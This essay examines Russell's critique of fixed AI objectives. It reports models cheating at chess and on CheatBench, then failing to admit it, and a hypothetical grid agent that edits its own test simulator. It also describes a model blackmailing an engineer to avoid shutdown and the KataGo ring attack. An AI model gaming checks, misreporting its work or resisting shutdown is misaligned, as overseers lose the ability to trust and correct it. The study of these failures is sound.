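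Medicine is another test of whether the assumption came from games. In the 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow fields such as medical diagnosis. A diagnosis is right or wrong, which makes it somewhat like a game result, but the best treatment depends on what the patient wants. If Russell is right that researchers mostly assumed a known objective even for treatment, they could make that assumption without a win condition. They could still have learned the habit from games and puzzles.

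Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has offered a simpler explanation. He was answering a sceptic who doubted that the standard model was standard, since hardly anyone seemed to defend it against Russell. Shah agreed that researchers had never deliberately decided to write down people's goals with certainty. But he said that nearly all their algorithms needed some specification of the goal, because that is how people do AI research. He included search, logic, constraint satisfaction and reinforcement learning as well as deep learning.

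Machine translation illustrates his point. Nobody can state exactly what makes a translation good, so researchers at IBM and elsewhere built systems that looked for the most probable English sentence given the French one, which a computer could calculate. In 2012, an American Scientist columnist tried the proverb "Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide" on Google Translate and got "A scalded cat fears cold water". He thought a skilled translator might have written "Once burned, twice shy". The program had a fixed objective because its algorithm needed one, and no game was involved.

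The only exception Shah knew of was human-robot interaction, where researchers had struggled with how hard objectives are to write down. Preference elicitation is another. Its researchers build programs that ask people questions before recommending anything, such as how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter commute. Such a program can still treat the answers as final, and from then on it follows the standard model. Russell himself was working on the problem by 1998, when he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from behaviour. His description of AI is therefore accurate as a generalisation about its main methods, but some researchers in the field had treated goals as unknown.

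### Wiener's warning

Game-playing also helped to produce one of the first warnings about fixed objectives. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), first given as a lecture in December 1959, discussed IBM's checkers programs, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener took this as proof that machines could escape their makers' full control. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for victory in those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

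His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Time matters because a slower factory with the same faulty objective would give its owner a chance to notice the unsold stock.

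Russell says that seeing Samuel's checkers program led Wiener to work out how people could lose control. This is roughly right, but Wiener had been writing about chess machines since 1948. According to Newell and Simon, he used them to establish the intellectual power of machines, as a premise for his social criticism. Samuel's program showed Wiener that a machine could outplay its maker, but it wasn't an example of a wrong objective, since its objective was to win and Samuel wanted it to win. For that part of the argument, Wiener used war, factories and old stories about wishes granted too literally.

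Samuel was unconvinced. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), arguing that any intentions it seemed to have were those its programmer had specified in advance, or others derived from them. In later comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel wrote of his "obsession with the dangers of automation", although he found one earlier paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, level-headed on the whole. Samuel had answered the fear that machines would develop a will of their own, but not the problem of a badly chosen objective. Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its programmer specified, and so would a checkers program with the wrong sign.

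### The version that the evidence supports

AI got the fixed objective mainly from older theories of rational choice, not from games, and neighbouring fields used it without drawing on chess. The more modest claim that games made the assumption easy to keep has better support. Shannon and Samuel deliberately chose problems with a definite goal, and the visible progress that followed gave researchers little reason to ask how they would find an objective when the task didn't provide one. It is hard to judge how much difference this made, because we can't observe how AI would have developed without chess. Russell's case against the standard model doesn't depend on the answer, since it needs only Shah's observation that nearly all of AI's algorithms require somebody to specify the goal.

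## What happens when the player can act outside the game

AlphaZero can output only legal chess moves, so its designers never had to include fair play in the objective. If a machine with the same objective could also send messages, spend money and run other programs, the rules would still define a win, but they would no longer limit what the machine could do to get one.

### The chess machine that cheats

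In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig imagine a game-playing machine that can act outside the game. It might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. They call these behaviours "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective".

The logic is the expected-value calculation that game programs already make. Suppose the machine uses AlphaZero's payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 and predicts these results:

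| Action | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Bribe the audience | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Seize computing power | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Blackmail the opponent into resigning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

A machine that can act outside the game has more ways to win. It can make noise so that its opponent blunders more often, or acquire extra computing power to search deeper. It could also blackmail or hypnotize the opponent into losing on purpose. It ranks blackmail highest, without any malice or desire for power, because the opponent's distress doesn't affect the payoff.

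Tournament rules forbid some of this. FIDE's Laws ban distracting the opponent, and an arbiter can declare the game lost. But a machine whose only objective is to win would weigh the penalty like any other consequence, so the rule works only when the arbiter is likely enough to catch the offence. If the arbiter discovers the bribe one time in twenty and the machine then forfeits, the expected payoff from bribery falls from 0.50 to 0.425, which is still better than honest play. At one time in ten, the payoff falls to 0.35 and the machine plays honestly.

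The machine must be able to act beyond the board and must know enough about the world to predict what will happen if it does. Ordinary chess programs meet neither condition, so the example was hypothetical when the fourth edition came out in 2020. Language models that operate computers now meet both to some degree.

### Language models against a chess engine

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian group that studies how people might lose control of AI, told several language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, which is far stronger than any of them. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the models played Black and entered their moves through a computer's command line, which also let them run other programs and change files. They had a text box, called a scratchpad, where they could reason before each move.

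Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that some models tampered with the game by consulting another copy of Stockfish, replacing their opponent or rewriting the position. The researchers ran hundreds of tests with each model. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's o1-preview cheated or tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. The version of o1 that OpenAI later released did not tamper with the game, but *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) lists o3, a later OpenAI model, among those that did.

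In one losing position, o1-preview reasoned that it only had to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" (quoted in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, Schneier on Security, 2025). Russell and Norvig had described similar reasoning.

Models cheated more when the prompt described Stockfish as "powerful". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first, but Klein reports that they cheated in most games after the researchers told them, among other things, that Stockfish was exceptionally strong. This fits the calculation above, in which the gain from cheating is larger when honest play is less likely to succeed.

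The study doesn't show that winning was these models' only objective. They were trained to predict text and then to do many other things, and "win" was an instruction they received, not the reward used to train them. A machine whose only objective was winning, and which had found a way to tamper, would have done so in nearly every game it was losing. The study is good evidence that tampering can occur in real systems, but weaker evidence that it occurs for the reason the textbook gives.

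### Repeats on newer models

In *CheatBench*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety ran similar tests on models from 2026 (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI agents 30 chess positions and 20 Go positions in which the agent had the better side. The prompt described the opponent, Stockfish or KataGo, as another model's agent. It also stated that the tournament was meant to evaluate playing ability and encouraged the agent to look around the files before its first move. One of those files revealed the address of a service that could rank moves. The benchmark counted an agent as cheating if it asked the service for a move or edited the game files, but not if it only found the address.

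Grok 4.7 cheated in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and GPT-6 Sol in 82%. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 2% for Claude Fable 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's average cheating rate across CheatBench's ten kinds of task was 75%, so its zero here doesn't indicate general honesty. These agents started from favourable positions and could have won by playing well, so models sometimes cheat even when the task isn't hopeless.

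The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced each company's own software with a general-purpose version, Muse Spark 1.3's rate in the board games rose from 50% to 94%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%.

Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine, in which agents faced Stockfish and could secretly query an engine. Valentine told the agents in the prompt that the test measured their ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". In the repeat, Phan and colleagues changed this one sentence to describe the test as a measure of the agent's chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop from 18 games to 3 is very unlikely to be chance. Phan and colleagues think the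 original sentence set an obviously impossible task and left the agents unsure what people expected of them.

Both versions of the prompt had the same win condition, so the agents must have been responding to something else as well, such as their guess at what the evaluators wanted.

### A boat with the wrong score

People often mention these experiments together with an older one, which went wrong for a different reason. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went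 the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players (OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016)).

The boat acted entirely within the game, using the ordinary controls and breaking no rules, so a more secure simulator would have made no difference. A more capable learner would have found the lagoon sooner.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. This means that the designer assigns a value Φ(s) to every state s, and moving from s to s′ earns

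γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ counts how many sections of the course the boat has completed, and γ is 1. Each section forwards earns a point and each section backwards costs one, so a boat that circles back to where it started has gained nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid out on every lap, and the boat never had to give any points back.

OpenAI also suggested letting the agent learn from human players, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race, a goal the score had left out. The case qualifies Russell's claim that games come with the objective built in. Chess players try to achieve checkmate, but a video game's score may be only loosely connected to what its players care about.

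### A right objective and a weak player

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, has also failed in a way that looks absurd to people, although its objective was sound and nobody tampered with anything. Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The attacker learned by playing KataGo instead of itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but in the game it could only place stones or pass. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to simulate 4,096 continuations per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

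The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only a move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

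More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it simulated ten million continuations per move. KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won hardly any games, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations per move.

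Wang and colleagues had earlier found another attack, which tricked KataGo into passing too soon and ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. Those rules gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained a few of the attacker's stones, so a critic could say the result depended on a technicality. The ring attack avoids this objection because KataGo loses the stones.

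### Telling the three faults apart

The boat was maximizing the wrong score. The language models in the chess tests had a correct win condition but too many available actions, and KataGo had a correct objective but played badly. Asking what would happen if each machine became better at achieving its objective helps tell these faults apart.

| Fault | Example | Effect of a more capable machine | Repair |
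|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | The boat in the lagoon | More points, still no race | A reward that reflects the race |
| Right win condition, too many available actions | A model that rewrites the chess position | More ways to tamper | Fewer actions, or an objective that covers their effects |
| Right objective, weak player | KataGo losing its ring of stones | Fewer losses | More training or deeper search |

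The boat and the tampering models both count as specification gaming, since they scored well in ways that people did not intend. KataGo does not, because it lost games it was trained to win. Its defeats matter to anyone who relies on AI in dangerous work, but they don't support Russell's case against fixed objectives, because a version of KataGo that was uncertain what people wanted would lose the same ring of stones if it had the same blind spot.

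The prediction that more capable machines find more ways to tamper has mixed support. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer planted clues than newer models did and were less likely to act on those they found. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating when it tested five recent models on cybersecurity tasks. It thinks that how developers train a model also has a large influence, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These findings are compatible, because a more capable model may notice more opportunities to cheat while its training affects whether it takes them.

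### Would "by the rules" be enough?

Some people think the chess experiments show only that the instruction was badly written. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that if you ask an AI to get from one place to another without banning jetpacks, you should not be surprised if it builds one. He thinks people who want AI to follow their rules have to state them exactly.

Editing a chess file isn't always cheating. A programmer would do it to check that Stockfish resigns in hopeless positions. A model that has access to the files, faces an unbeatable opponent and has been told only to win could reasonably treat the task as a computing puzzle rather than a chess game. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes a similar misunderstanding. Asked for a chess engine written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, OpenAI's Codex produced early drafts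 in which an existing Python library handled the rules and CSS only drew the board. Agents could follow such a restriction when the request stated it.

However, the omission can't explain everything. Different models received the same instructions in CheatBench's board games, and their cheating rates ranged from zero to 100%. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. A win with an engine's help is therefore little evidence of the model's own chess ability, even if the model didn't mean to cheat.

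Phan and colleagues tried to stop the cheating by adding "Don't cheat!" to their prompts. In chess, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then never cheated, but Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. Averaged over all ten kinds of task, cheating scores fell from 47% to 3% for Astra, from 46% to 13% for Fable, from 37% to 17% for Muse Spark and from 75% to 59% for Gemini. With a milder reminder to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, Gemini's score rose slightly, from 75% to 80%.

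The British tests also had clear rules, and all five models still broke them or went outside what the task allowed. Across 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one task, which the testers had accidentally made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026).

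A model also does not always follow a rule that it has recognised. In a CheatBench task about designing proteins, a checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The model found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at or copy the file, and opened it in its next action.

Developers can reduce this kind of disobedience. In a newer test by the security company Gray Swan, which covered 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time (TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

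Suppose a machine always obeys the limits added to its goal of winning at chess. If told to win "by the rules", it could not consult another engine during the game or distract its opponent, because the rules of tournament chess forbid both. But those rules don't limit how much computing power a player may acquire in the month before a tournament. "Obey the law" would stop the machine from stealing computing power, but not from buying up chips that a hospital needed. "Play fairly" might rule that out, but the machine would have to work out what people consider fair, which no chess rulebook defines.

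A list of prohibitions also works badly if the machine takes everything else as permitted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI partly blamed the misbehaviour of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on "interpreting user instructions too permissively". Phan and colleagues left most prohibitions out of their prompts because people don't normally list every dishonest way of doing a job. An interviewer who sets a writing test expects the candidate to know that copying someone else's answer isn't allowed.

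A simpler remedy for chess is to take away the extra actions. A model that can only submit legal moves is in the same position as AlphaZero, and it can still do everything it needs to play chess. An assistant that books travel or runs a business would be useless under the same restriction, because it has to send messages, spend money and change files to do its job.

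## Why real goals cannot be stated like a win condition

A machine that drives on public roads or spends money needs an objective that accounts for how its actions affect people. Russell illustrates the difficulty of stating such an objective with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Take me to the airport."

### What the passenger leaves out

As Russell told Carroll, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport doesn't mean "at all costs". If an earthquake has brought down San Francisco's Bay Bridge, the car shouldn't drive into the bay, or take a 200-mile detour and arrive an hour after the flight has left. A human driver would know when to give up. The instruction also leaves out how much risk to take. Russell has ridden in taxis that constantly risked disaster to save a little time, and in others so cautious that he wanted to tell the driver to hurry up. The car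 also affects people who never gave it an instruction, such as a cyclist it overtakes or the drivers stuck behind it.

A self-driving car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, as Russell and Norvig point out in *Artificial Intelligence*. If the designer added a rule that the car must reach the airport, it would still choose a 50-minute drive with a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury over a 40-minute drive with a two-in-a-million chance, even if the slower drive made the passenger miss the flight.

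The designer therefore needs an exchange rate between minutes and risk. If each one-in-a-million chance of injury counts as 5 minutes, the fast drive totals 40 + 10 = 50 minutes and the careful one 50 + 5 = 55, so the car drives fast. If it counts as 20 minutes, the totals are 80 and 70, and the car drives carefully. A rate that suits someone with hours to spare may not suit someone whose gate closes in 45 minutes. Comfort and courtesy to other drivers need their own rates. No rulebook specifies these numbers, just as none specified the weight that Wu gave to the score in KataGo.

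Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for a designer to find. But people trade safety against time whenever they choose a driving speed, and a designer can find weights that most passengers accept without proving that they are correct. Things the designer never thought to include are harder to deal with, because their weight is zero.

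### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

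If this process settles at a final state, every unscored attribute ends up at its floor. If an unscored attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a scored one.

That does little harm if the floors are tolerable. The main theorem covers the case where they are intolerably low. For any level of utility u, however low, the machine will eventually push people's utility to u or below if at least one unscored attribute has a low enough floor, whichever attributes the designer scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every u if and only if, for every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation,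 because each further gain in a scored attribute is worth less while each further loss elsewhere hurts more.

Suppose a taxi company's planning software splits a budget of 10 into a for punctuality and b for safety. The true value of a plan is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the software scores each plan only by a.

| Punctuality (a) | Safety (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
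| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

If the company starts at (2, 8), the software raises the true value until the budget is split evenly. A manager who checked the results at that point would conclude that punctuality was a good objective. By (8, 2) the whole gain is gone, and the true value then falls without limit as b approaches zero. The last step in the table moves only 0.09 of the budget but lowers the true value by about 2.3. (The example fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are ln a and ln b, which have no floor.) If the law required the company to spend at least 1 on safety, the software would spend the rest on punctuality, and the true value could not fall below 2.2.

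The goal of a program that only has to win at chess can be stated completely, because the result of the game is the only thing that matters and the program scores it.

The referees of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) accepted the mathematics but disagreed about how much it explains. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one complained that the result depended heavily on the assumption that utility and resource use rise with every attribute. The same referee restated the main theorem in a way that sounded almost circular, saying that utility can fall without limit unless a machine can go arbitrarily far without making it fall. Another welcomed the paper for making precise a point that Russell had stated only informally. The theorem shows what follows when the things people care about compete for the same resources, but not whether they compete in a particular case. Better brakes, for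 example, might make a taxi safer and also let it drive faster.

An objective can also fail when it leaves nothing out. The 2025 paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that this can happen when the objective includes even a small reward for something that is useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose a taxi earns 100 points for each passenger it delivers, and each trip takes 40 minutes. Its designer adds 5 points for every minute with a full tank, because a taxi needs fuel. Carrying passengers earns 2.5 points a minute and waiting beside the pump earns 5, so the taxi stays at the pump and carries no one.

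### The evidence from social media

Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change their users, because it is easier to find things that a more predictable person will click on. He says this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism, and he told Carroll that these algorithms were already having a serious negative effect on the world.

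Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same example. The utility of their imaginary platform is the sum of its scores for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best possible feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. Software that counts only revenue and quality of engagement, with equal weight, scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others. The total falls to about 14.1, a substantial but limited loss.

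Real platforms have more complicated objectives than clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. They tested the algorithm in February 2023 with 806 users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

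The algorithm's choices were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, according to the 2023 preprint of the same study. Readers felt worse about their political opponents afterwards. They also said they valued the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is good evidence that engagement, used as a proxy for what people say they want, can differ from it. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts that agreed with them, so asking people what they want isn't a complete solution.

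The study measured immediate reactions to about 20 tweets, but Russell's claim is about lasting changes in people. Researchers working with Meta looked for such changes during the 2020 US election by switching some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

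Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that switching an algorithm off might reveal little about its effects because some of them persist. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off for existing users had no comparable effect. It had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off.

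So a feed can change what people think. But neither switch changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The experiment also doesn't show that maximising engagement caused the change in views. The algorithm picked posts with several times as many likes, but Gauthier and colleagues note that its effects also depend on the platform owner's preferences.

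Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that changed the ranking itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, they used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election, comparing the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another added news from 95 credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it grows in two and a half years on average in the United States.

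This supports Russell only weakly. The effect was small, although the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Even if an alternative ranking reduces polarisation, the original may not have increased it, since extra news could help people whose hostility came from somewhere else. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides more direct support. In its controlled experiment, personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. This isolates the mechanism better, but the experiment was not run on a real platform.

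The time people spent on each site also complicates Russell's picture. If a platform's ranking already maximised time, any change to the ranking should reduce it. The alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. X's ranking was therefore not maximising desktop time, either because it optimised imperfectly or because it was optimising for something else. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues tested whether feeds make people easier to predict, which is the most distinctive part of Russell's claim.

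### Fixing the objective after each failure

Many engineers would reply that nobody expects to get an objective right the first time. One of the NeurIPS referees argued that creating and testing an objective is part of building any system for a specific task. The record so far supports them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty reward were benign and that designers could typically fix the reward. Spizzirri also thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and people monitoring it.

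Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows when revising the objective works. When punctuality is at 8 and safety is at 2, a little more safety is worth four times as much as a little more punctuality, so the taxi company should switch to scoring safety. If it switches whenever the two get too far apart, it can keep both close to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that such revisions help assumes that the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, wastes no resources, and leaves people able to change its objective.

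A referee objected that the designers would have to know the true utility to choose which attributes to score, and could then give that utility to the machine. With two attributes, this overstates what they need to know, because the company needs to know only which attribute is scarcer, and it would learn that from a run of accidents. With thousands of attributes, some of which nobody measures, the objection is much stronger.

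Revision also depends on people noticing the error. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator meant to test its code. Outages fall and the tests pass, so the engineers see an improving record until a serious blackout. They cannot detect the problem from the outage count, because the agent has learned to improve that count.

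Even a visible error may be hard to undo. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, a mild example, restoring the chronological feed did not reverse the changes in whom people followed or what they thought. Unlike a researcher using a simulator, the platform cannot return its users to their starting state, even if it replaces its ranking algorithm overnight.

Russell argues that each correction rules out only one bad plan. He asked Carroll to imagine telling a powerful machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The machine gets rid of the humans who produce the gas. If people forbid it in advance to kill anyone, it runs a decades-long social media campaign to persuade them not to have children, and humanity dies out anyway. The story assumes that the machine can do such things before its makers have seen it fail on a smaller scale, which the engineers doubt. But it shows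 why an objective that has survived many corrections may still be unsafe for a machine that can find plans its predecessors could not.

Marklund and colleagues try to quantify how much a designer would have to specify in advance. Their theorem applies to a highly capable machine with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. To keep such a machine safe, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) · D(v ‖ w)

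bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that the machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. The threshold for acceptable performance is v, and w is roughly what people would get from a machine pursuing an objective unrelated to their wishes. D measures how different the two are, treating each as the probability of a yes-or-no event. If v is 0.5 and w is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits.

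That is only half a megabyte, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too large to be practical, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of acceptable outcomes in case some proved unattainable. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being vastly rarer than one in a thousand. The basic theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that people dislike a flooded kitchen can guess how they feel about a flooded bathroom. An extension of the theorem lets the machine generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them.

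Marklund and colleagues recommend either limiting the machine's capabilities or continually updating its objective. The second remedy incorporates much of the engineers' reply, but it works only while people can still make the updates. Russell told Carroll that expecting to switch off a misbehaving superintelligent machine is like losing to AlphaGo and planning to play a better move. The comparison applies only to machines that can foresee the attempt and have some way to prevent it. Today's route planners, for example, are not such machines.

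### Knowing what people meant

Another reply is that a truly intelligent machine would never make such mistakes, because it would understand that "take me to the airport" doesn't mean driving into the bay. Russell attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell a strong form of this view, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will naturally act in ways that benefit people. He asks why it would choose people, since there are perhaps a thousand times as many Antarctic krill and a naturally beneficial machine might as well serve them. He concludes that designers have to build in the connection between intelligence and human benefit.

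Knowing what someone wants is different from acting on it. A taxi driver who takes a tourist the long way round to increase the fare understands that the tourist wants the short route. If the taxi company's software had the correct formula for the true value, ln a + ln b, it could calculate how bad (9.9, 0.1) would be. But if its objective were still to maximise a, it would choose that plan anyway. The formula could even make things worse, by helping the software to predict when managers would object and to hide the cuts to safety. In CheatBench's protein task, Claude Opus 5 similarly broke a rule it had just stated.

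The reply is stronger when people use the machine's understanding. Designers don't have to write down every exception if they can build a machine whose objective is to do what the passenger means. A language model can already work out that a passenger would rather miss a flight than drown, without anyone listing earthquakes in advance. Russell's proposal also relies on machines learning what people want, so he has no reason to reject this part of the argument.

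Understanding what the passenger wants is not enough, however, because the passenger may not have decided what to do if the bridge falls, and may want something unfair to the cyclist. Designers also have to make the machine act on what it understands. They depend on training for this, and training rewards what they can measure, such as people's ratings of the machine's answers or a trained model's predictions of such ratings. A machine that learns to get good ratings may understand exactly what people meant and still give them something else.

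## Language models trained on tasks with checkable answers

Developers train a language model in stages, each with a different objective. The model learns first to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and then to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. The standard model describes the later stages better than the first, and training on checkable problems restores much of what made games convenient.

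### Predicting text

In the prediction stage, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is

−log p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If the passage reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is only 0.11. Maia learned to predict human chess moves from the same kind of loss.

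This objective is fixed and exactly known, but it does not require the model to achieve anything in the world. The text already exists, and the model's outputs cannot change it. A social media algorithm might get more clicks by changing its users, whereas a language model in this stage can lower its loss only by predicting better. Greater capability therefore gives the model no new way to lower its loss by causing harm.

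Russell's worry that a model will copy people's aims along with their words applies to this stage. In a written statement published by US senator Chuck Schumer's office, Russell said that nobody can determine what the copied objectives are. He told Amitabh Sinha of The Indian Express, in the interview *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that the systems acquire these objectives "for themselves". Russell fears that a machine that learned from human writing how much people want to live will try to keep itself running, rather than use that knowledge to protect people.

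As evidence, he cites laboratory tests in which a model has information suggesting that somebody may switch it off. In one, Hindustan Times reports, a system searched the responsible engineer's email, found that he was doing something wrong, and blackmailed him. Such tests show that a model can resist being switched off when given a motive and an opportunity. They are weaker evidence of a lasting wish to survive, because a model that has learned to imitate millions of people need not have a single set of aims. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the prompt tends to evoke a particular human persona. A story about an engineer who is about to switch off a model may evoke a character who fights back, while a request for a recipe does not. The paper still describes this as dangerous, since some of those characters would deceive people to preserve themselves.

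If Russell is right about imitation, the standard model doesn't explain the fault, because nobody has yet given the machine an objective for its actions. He told Sinha that the objective should be to further human interests and nothing else, which excludes the machine's survival and its maker's profits. Developers who want that objective have to add it in later training.

### Learning from people's ratings

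A model that only predicts text may answer a question with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. Developers therefore train it further to be helpful and polite, and to refuse some requests, as Russell explained to ERR. They usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

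1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

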